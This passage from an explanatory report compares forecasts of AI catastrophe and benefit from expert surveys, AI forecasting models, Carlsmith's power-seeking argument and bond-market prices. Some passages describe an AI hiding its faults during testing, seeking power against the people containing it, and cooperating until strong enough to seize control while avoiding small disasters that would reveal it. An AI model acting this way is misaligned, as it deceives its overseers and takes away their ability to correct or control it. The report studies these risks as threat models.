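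LEAP's experts gave a probability of 5% by 2100, less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT for the same threshold. The difference probably reflects who answered more than a decline in concern. The XPT figure came from about 30 people, many with a long-standing interest in existential risk, whereas LEAP's experts include economists and a wide range of policy researchers.

LEAP's organisers also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share falls to about 30%. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every possible cause of catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others treated the risks that don't involve AI as large and separate. They may partly be disagreeing about labels. If a government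 launched nuclear missiles on the advice of a faulty AI system, one forecaster might call it an AI catastrophe and another a nuclear war.

### Smaller disasters

The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters in the XPT were far less worried than experts about AI catastrophe, but their general caution about dramatic forecasts doesn't seem to extend to events of this size.

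Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance it will come by 2035. For the experts, this means an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by accidents with military systems.

Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model voluntarily. Those who expected a later one argued that voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how a product is used after its release.

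On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was a severe restriction, but it didn't count under the survey's wording because Anthropic had already released the models.

The experts also expected political and financial harms to rise with faster progress. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040, compared with two today. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

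### Longer lives, more wealth and the same satisfaction

LEAP's tenth survey, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute again asked for forecasts under both slow and rapid progress.

| Median expert forecast | Latest figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

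US life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. Over the next 77 years, the median expert expects it to rise by 16 years if AI progress is rapid and by six if it is slow. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms the best human scientists by 2030, yet the forecast has lives lengthening only a little faster than they did through postwar medicine and public health. Amodei's lifespan of 150 is 55 years above the rapid-progress forecast. Many panelists expected the gains to go mostly to richer Americans. Others pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer than Americans, so the United States could gain years just by catching up.

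The difference of more than a million deaths a year from the three diseases is one of the largest benefits in the survey, but half a million people would still be dying of them two decades after AI had surpassed human researchers. Many forecasters doubted that new drugs were the main need, because poverty and weak health systems keep many people from getting treatment. Several of the more hopeful forecasters thought AI might reduce poverty itself.

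The experts expected rapid AI progress to raise growth more in rich countries than in poor ones. Their median forecast for advanced economies in 2050 was 5% a year, compared with a recent trend of 2%. For emerging and developing economies it was close to 6%, only slightly above the 4.4% of 2025 and no higher than in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, closing the usual path out of poverty, in which workers move from farms into factories. This outlook is nearly the opposite of Amodei's "dream scenario", in which poor countries grow by 20% a year.

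Growth is also the only benefit for which the published results include the probability of an extreme outcome. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will grow by at least 10% a year in 2050, and the same chance that emerging economies will grow by at least 11%. Under the same assumption, the experts' median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 was 5%, about half the chance they gave to growth that fast. The published medians for longevity don't show what chance any expert gave to a life expectancy of 120.

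Few panelists expected people to feel much better about their lives. In 2025, people worldwide rated their lives 5.44 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 were 5.5 or 5.6, and none was above 6.1, even with rapid progress. The panelists noted that the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and the recent inflation had barely moved the average. Some added that the new wealth would be poorly shared, or that people might lose their sense of purpose. But if a pandemic barely moved the average, the end of malaria might not move it much either, so these forecasts are weak evidence that AI would fail to improve people's lives.

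The organisers also tried to estimate AI's value by asking how much money the average US chatbot user would need to give it up for a month. The median forecast was about $450 for 2026 and, assuming rapid progress, $1,500 for 2030. A few very heavy users raise the average, so the typical user would probably accept much less.

### What economists expect

LEAP's growth forecasts come from a panel in which only about a fifth of the experts are economists. To examine the US economy more closely, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (company staff and policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it.

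The economists' median forecast for annual growth was 2.5% for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, which is slightly above the current rate and above most official projections. The forecasts for 2045–2049 were higher and varied more when forecasters assumed rapid AI progress by 2030.

| Group | One-in-ten chance of growth below | Median | One-in-ten chance of growth above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.0% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
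| AI experts | 2.3% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Public | 2.5% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The economists' 3.5% is less than the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, though population growth was faster then. At 3.5%, output doubles every 20 years, compared with every 28 years at 2.5%. Their upper figure of 7%, a rate no large rich economy has sustained in modern times, would double it every ten years.

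Each figure in the table is a median, so it describes a typical respondent's uncertainty but does not show how much respondents disagreed. Karger and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Averaging raises the growth rate with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded from 7.0% to 8.4% for the economists. For the AI experts it reaches 10%, the ceiling the researchers had set to stop a few outliers from dominating the result. Some individual forecasts were well above 10%, so the AI experts' figure is only a lower limit.

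Economists gave several reasons for expecting so little growth from such capable AI. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity figures. An ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips could also hold growth back. A few thought that in the rapid scenario, mass departures from the workforce, social unrest or existential risk might reduce growth, so the low end of their range doesn't only reflect disappointing AI.

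In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be in the labor force in 2050, down from 62% now. Karger and colleagues compared this with the forecast for slow progress and estimated that AI would account for roughly half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth in the rapid scenario, up from 71%.

Karger and colleagues then found that most of the disagreement about the long run did not come from different views of AI progress. People who imagined the same highly capable AI still disagreed about how it would affect the economy. Similarly, the skeptics and the worried participants in the 2023 project on AI risk mostly agreed that very capable AI would arrive this century, though they disagreed about its risks. News of another impressive model will therefore not resolve either disagreement.

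On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability and the superforecasters gave it 12.6%. Respondents were predicting how a panel of experts would later judge the state of AI, as in the LEAP question whose results the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct, so these figures are not quite the probability of rapid progress itself.

### Rising expectations, 2025 to 2026

LEAP surveys the same panelists each time, so its organisers can tell whether people have changed their minds. Their first survey, in summer 2025, asked how important AI would be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade") and electricity is at level 8 ("of the century"). Level 9 is for technologies as important as agriculture, and level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

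They repeated the question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

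About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The outcome experts considered most likely changed more, with the share choosing "technology of the century" rising from 38% to 53%. By 2026, the average expert gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The scale measures only importance, so a level 10 outcome could be wonderful or terrible. In a separate question, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

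In the same survey, the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, was 2050. That date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and it reaches 50% some years later.

### The MIT study's broader catastrophe

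A month after that survey closed, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's experts had just put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2030 at 0.3%.

The study, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, which was designed to bring out the reasons for disagreement without letting the most senior person dominate. A panel of 272 experts from 37 countries rated risks anonymously in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, they could read one another's ratings and reasons and revise their own. Experts rated only the risks within their expertise. The 24 risks came from an earlier catalogue and included cyberattacks, false information, job losses, discrimination and environmental damage. Commonwealth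 Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, had no influence on the results.

For each risk, the experts divided 100% probability among the study's five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody would take further measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming that people would take sensible, cost-effective ones ("pragmatic mitigations"). The table shows the average probability of the catastrophic level for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

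| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | over 5% |

Most of the difference from LEAP comes from how "catastrophe" is defined. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy is enough to reach the top of the MIT scale, whereas LEAP's global catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths.

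The two projects also differ greatly in the financial loss they treat as equivalent to one death, which is each financial threshold divided by the matching number of deaths.

| Question | Deaths needed | Or financial loss | Loss equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, smaller harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| MIT study, catastrophe | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| LEAP, global catastrophe | over 800 million | does not count | none |

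Financial losses reach the top level of the MIT scale far more easily than other harms do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have focused on whichever type of harm was easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. For instance, permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths instead of one million.

LEAP's smaller harm event, which has the same financial threshold, is therefore a closer match than its global catastrophe. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, in the same range as the MIT figures. The match is still loose because LEAP's event can also qualify with only 50 deaths, which should make it more likely, while the MIT experts could count slow, cumulative harms such as rising inequality.

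The format may also have pushed the MIT estimates up. Someone with no idea how bad a risk might be could split 100% evenly over the five severity levels, giving catastrophe 20%. Even with mitigations in place, the experts gave at least a 5% chance of catastrophe to each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works better for some groups than for others. It is hard to see how uneven performance could kill a million people or cost $100 billion within five years. The MIT figures are also means, whereas LEAP's are medians.

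Adding the 24 probabilities together would be a mistake because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon, for example, would fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't work for overlapping categories. *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026) advises against combining the probabilities. The averages imply only that the chance of some catastrophe, as the study defines it, is at least 21.5%, the figure for the most dangerous category.

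News reports made the figures sound deadlier. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". Its opening did not mention that financial or political harm could receive the same rating.

The study is more useful for comparing risks, since the experts used the same scale for all of them. They expected mitigations to help most with competition between developers and with dangerous capabilities, where their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points. Their estimates for environmental damage and inequality stayed above 10%, perhaps because they thought these problems came from the wider economy and couldn't be fixed by safeguards on AI models. But the researchers described the mitigations very briefly, so two experts may have had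 quite different policies in mind.

### Four AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing estimates of catastrophic risk made by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four highest-ranked models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each week, every model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

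The published estimate is the median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. The next table compares the first results with those of LEAP's experts, who had a similar definition of catastrophe and made no assumption about the pace of AI.

| Global catastrophe | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
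| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100 are two to three times as high as the experts'. The estimates also vary between models, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%, five times as high.

The estimates can also change from week to week. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford 2026), written in October, gives the AI forecast for 2050 as less than 5%. People rarely change their estimate of a risk decades away because of one week's news, and it isn't obvious that a model should. Frequent updates would be more useful if the institute could separate real changes in risk from ordinary variation between runs.

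AIRO's figures for AI-caused catastrophe are close to those AI experts gave in the XPT in 2022 (0.35%, 5% and 12%). This may be a coincidence, or the models could be partly repeating old human estimates, since the XPT results have been online since 2023 and the models search for relevant material before they answer. If so, AIRO would not be an independent check on the experts. The four models also come from only two companies and presumably learned from much of the same text, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

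Automation does make some experiments practical, such as those that require hundreds of related probabilities, which a person would tire of giving. The institute has each model forecast how capable the best AI will be six months later, then repeat its risk forecasts assuming AI turns out more capable than it forecast. When the models assumed a capability level that they gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded, their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

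### How good the AI forecasters are

The case for taking AIRO seriously rests on the models' accuracy on other forecasts. ForecastBench, which the institute also runs, scores AI systems on questions whose answers are unknown when they submit their forecasts. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best language models. The next month, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented a specialised system that matched superforecasters. Several systems had matched them by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

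The test covers two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions concern figures such as share prices and economic statistics, whose past values a computer can look up quickly. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

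Critics doubt that the comparison is fair. Good Judgment's main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that constantly improving AI systems are compared with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the matter because it recruits and manages many superforecasters. The institute has to estimate statistically how the 2024 forecasters would do on later questions, and it agrees that these estimates become less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

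A second problem is that forecasters on market questions can see the market's own price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 human and AI forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 did worse than the price on these questions, so an entrant that copied it would have beaten most of them. None did better than the price by more than luck could explain, given how many were tested. Strong results on these questions therefore show that a system can recognise a good forecast when it has one, but are weaker evidence that it could produce one alone. It would have to do so for human extinction, because no market gives a trustworthy price for that.

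AI systems seem to add information that market forecasts lack. On 1,610 harder market questions, *AIA Forecaster* did slightly worse than the market, but the average of its forecasts and the market's was more accurate than the market alone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that by November 2026, AI forecasters had equalled or beaten the best humans on ordinary questions in more than one competition.

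### From next month to 2100

None of these tests includes a global catastrophe, so using the models to forecast one assumes that their accuracy carries over from very different questions. The usual scoring method makes it hard to judge whether it does. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The best model in October 2025 scored 0.101.

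If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster gives f, the error adds (f − p)² to the expected Brier score. If the true risk of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster gives 0.1%, the penalty is 0.009², or about 0.00008, which is less than a thousandth of that model's score. A forecaster could therefore understate every rare risk tenfold and still score about as well as the best. The difference between 0.3% and 3% matters enormously to a government but barely changes a Brier score.

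Many of the most useful forecasts are also conditional, such as the risk of catastrophe if AI progress is rapid. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect the systems to improve gradually but still think top superforecasters are better. They are preparing a new test that uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can replay a game from a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with history.

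Forecasters have been particularly bad at predicting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best of them, both human and machine, have underestimated it every year. One of its examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved. LEAP's experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040, but a quarter of them put the chance below 30%.

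Forecasters may have made a single mistake, underestimating AI between 2022 and 2026, which affected many questions because AI abilities tend to improve together. Alternatively, their usual method may fail for AI. Good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when a technology keeps doing things for the first time. If the method is the problem, it could make estimates of cures and growth too low, as well as estimates of catastrophe.

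LEAP's conditional forecasts of what rapid progress would bring can be right even if the panelist misjudges the pace of AI. They can still be wrong if the panelist misjudges what very capable AI would do, and Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about growth was over that question.

The accuracy of long-range forecasts is almost untested, since researchers rarely wait decades for results. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, which covered only human forecasters. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on early questions had almost no relation to their estimates of the risks by 2100. Choosing the best short-range forecasters, human or AI, may therefore do little to narrow the range of extinction estimates.

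Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses, which AIRO also collects, because people can observe such losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. LEAP's experts, for example, thought the event with at least 50 deaths (or $100 billion in damage) was about 31 times as likely by 2050 as the one with 800 million deaths. If the probability fell steadily between those points, every tenfold increase in deaths would cut it by a little over a third. Researchers could then compare that rate of decline with the numbers of AI accidents that kill 50, 500 or 5,000 people.

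This would work best for dangers that occur at every scale, such as power grid failures or engineered diseases. It would work badly for the takeover that Amadori and colleagues describe, in which an AI system cooperates until it is strong enough to seize power. Such a system would have reason to avoid causing small disasters first, so a decade with few accidents would do little to reassure someone who fears a takeover.

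## Estimates inferred from arguments and market prices

Researchers can also estimate the chance of an extreme outcome indirectly. One method is to break an argument for catastrophe into steps, assign each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Another is to infer from bond prices what investors seem to believe about the future.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known stepwise estimate is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would make possible.

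If such a system had goals its makers didn't intend, it might seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it.

His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

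1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%). The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised tools do the work instead.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65%).
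5. The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that is safe in every possible situation, but perhaps not one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. Testing would also reveal many faults before release. But a system might hide its faults, or a company might release a system it knows is faulty for fear of losing to a rival.

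The first four premises multiply to about a 14% chance that AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage. That is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, and AI systems could do that much damage without killing anyone. Hadshar lists the 14% beside the XPT's forecasts of a global catastrophe, where it is easy to misread.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Lowering all six probabilities by ten percentage points cuts the product to 1.6%. Raising them all by ten, with the last capped at 100%, lifts it to 12.7%, about eight times as high. Yet few people could say whether their confidence in the third premise is 40% or 50%.

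Carlsmith ran similar tests, in which his low and high figures for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. That increase doesn't require a large change to any one probability, since raising each of the first five by 15% of its value (from 40% to 46%, for example) doubles the product.

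### Superforecasters on the same premises

With funding from Open Philanthropy, Good Judgment later had superforecasters estimate the same six probabilities. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports their median estimates. The table also shows the running product of each set of figures.

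| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humans lose power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

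The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and the products of the first four probabilities are still close. Nearly all the disagreement is about what happens after the first trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith put the chance that such damage would lead to existential catastrophe at 38% (40% × 95%), while the superforecasters' medians imply 2%. Evidence that AI is becoming more capable, or that its goals are hard to control, would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement. It might help more to learn how well governments and companies recover from a serious AI failure.

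Part of the gap comes from the sixth premise, which depends on whether a future run by AI systems would be bad. Someone who expects those systems to be conscious and content, or to want roughly what people want, might think it wouldn't be. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of ethics and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. But replacing the superforecasters' 40% for this premise with his 95% raises the product of their probabilities to only 0.5%, still a tenth of his.

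The superforecasters' overall probability that all six premises are true was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Such a gap can arise even if every forecaster is consistent, because the product of medians can differ from the median of each person's product. For example, three people might estimate the probabilities of two steps as 80% and 10%, 10% and 80%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the three people's own products are 8%, 8% and 1%, which have a median of 8%.

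### Does multiplying understate the risk?

Several critics think splitting up the problem this way makes the estimate too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the report's steps are about avoiding a catastrophe, when they should be about reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review mentions a similar complaint from Nate Soares that the risk may be more naturally seen as a set of alternative routes, any of which would be enough to cause catastrophe. Five independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a total risk of 23%. The same dispute about the default outcome divided skeptics and worried experts in the 2023 project.

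People's habits may also lower the product of the steps' probabilities. Someone who won't give any step more than 90% can't reach a total above 53% with six steps, or above 12% with twenty, however convinced they are by the argument. People also find it hard to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, safeguards have failed repeatedly, so a forecaster who pictures today's world at step five will probably give too low a probability.

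The six premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. A company might release a system that looks dangerous, researchers might build one out of curiosity, or a system too limited to meet the definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith accepts that multiplying the premises' probabilities therefore gives a lower bound, even for the kind of catastrophe he had in mind, and would add a percentage point or two to his 5%. That estimate also excludes dangers that don't come from power-seeking AI, such as people using obedient systems for terrible ends.

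He replied in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that not splitting a claim into steps is also risky, because it can hide how many conditions must all be true. Some events do require many conditions. He also reworked the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Versions in which each step describes things going well gave a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

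These checks are weak, as he partly concedes, because by then he was used to the six-step version and had tried to make his numbers agree. A better test would randomly assign half of a group to the three-step version and half to the six-step one. The number of steps may matter, judging by the superforecasters' other answers. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it arrived by then, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The product is 2.4%, twelve times the six-step product, though the extra 130 years must account for some of the difference.

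Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and they had little track record on long-range questions. He did count their low estimates as a reason for doubt, along with financial market prices, which don't seem to reflect expectations of explosive growth.

### Why both extremes should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the case for consulting markets in January 2023. They argued that investors who expected either extreme from AI would save less, because people who expect to be rich or dead soon have little or no reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract the remaining savings, which would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation).

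Suppose a woman lends a dollar for a year at a real rate r. She values next year's dollars less than today's for three reasons. She is impatient, which takes off ρ. She may not be alive to spend them, which takes off δ, the yearly hazard rate of extinction. She will also be richer by the growth rate g, so an extra dollar will matter less to her. How much less depends on γ, her aversion to uneven consumption. If γ is 1, doubling her spending halves the value of an extra dollar. If γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. She will lend only if the interest makes up for all three:

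r = ρ + δ + γg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues include the risk of death in ρ, but writing it as a separate term makes the effect of extinction easier to see.

An example of the good extreme sets ρ at 1%, δ at zero and γ at 1. With growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Real rates never went above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues studied.

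If there were a 50% chance that humanity would be extinct next year, with no impatience and no growth, someone who borrowed $10 would have only a 50% chance of having to repay it. She would therefore break even if she owed $20, a real interest rate of 100%. The simple sum in the formula is accurate only for smaller risks, where each 1% of yearly extinction risk adds about one percentage point to the rate.

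### Interest rates at the end of 2022

The real rate on 30-year US government debt ended 2022 at 1.6%. To see what this implied about AI, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI, a technology as important as the industrial revolution, might arrive in any given year. They assumed its arrival would bring a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30% a year. The table shows how much different beliefs about its arrival would add to the 30-year real rate.

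| Chance of transformative AI | Percentage points added |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Chow and colleagues concluded from market prices that investors firmly rejected the arrival of transformative AI within ten years and gave no great weight to its arrival within 30 to 50. The ten-year claim is more convincing. Their model predicts a real interest rate of 2.8% if there is no chance of transformative AI, which was 1.2 points above the actual rate. That error is as large as the predicted effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Rates also rose by about two points during 2022, which they attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

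The model also implies that interest rates would be a poor guide to which extreme investors expect. Changing the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from zero to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A bond pays the same number of dollars in every future, but those dollars would be worth nothing if humanity were extinct and very little if people were enormously rich. If investors thought there was a 50% chance of one extreme or the other within 30 years, the price of a 30-year bond would fall by about half, almost regardless of which extreme they thought more likely. That would add roughly 2.3 percentage points a year to its return.

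The evidence for the theory's two halves is very uneven. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds data from 89 countries and finds that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates.

Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on extinction, so they looked at how individuals respond to their own risk of death. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that Americans who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less. These results support the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but they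 don't support the further claim that bond prices would reflect a rising risk to everyone.

The Malawi result also counts against the theory in one respect. If AI lengthened lives, as optimists hope, people would have more years to pay for and more reason to save, which would lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that different kinds of economic growth can affect saving differently. Someone who expects to have more of today's goods may want to spend now, while someone who expects a treatment for aging to go on sale in ten years may want to save for it.

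Share prices are even harder to interpret. Fast growth would raise future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. Fear of extinction would lower share prices and could cancel out the effect of hopes for growth.

### Bond yields around AI releases

The level of interest rates depends on too many things to isolate the effect of AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looks at how rates changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It uses the yields on US government bonds, meaning the yearly return to a buyer who holds a bond until it is repaid.

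If investors expected AI to bring either extreme, signs of progress should have raised yields. Yields fell instead, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks after the release.

Other news also affects bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often these produced changes as large as those around the model releases. For ten-year bonds, less than 1% of the sets did so over the 15 trading days before and after each date, and 4% did over 30 days either side. A second test, which makes weaker assumptions about when companies release models, found an effect in the shorter window but not in the longer one. No single release explains the result. For example, it changes little without the pair of releases that came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. However,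 leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates can make the result statistically insignificant.

They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters then moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases followed by an earlier date, and did not clearly change around the other 13. The S&P 500 index and shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA hardly departed from their usual paths in either group.

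According to the Ramsey rule, a lower r means that at least one term on the other side of the equation fell. The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), concluded that investors had come to expect slower growth, a lower chance of extinction, or both. With γ set to 2, the current version estimates that the average release changed expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 percentage points.

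The second figure multiplied by 30 releases is 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with at least a 2.93% yearly chance of an extreme outcome, or about 59% over 30 years. But the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, which is too low for investors to have believed this unless they also expected the economy to shrink. The simple model can't be right if taken literally, and Andrews and Farboodi call its assumptions implausible.

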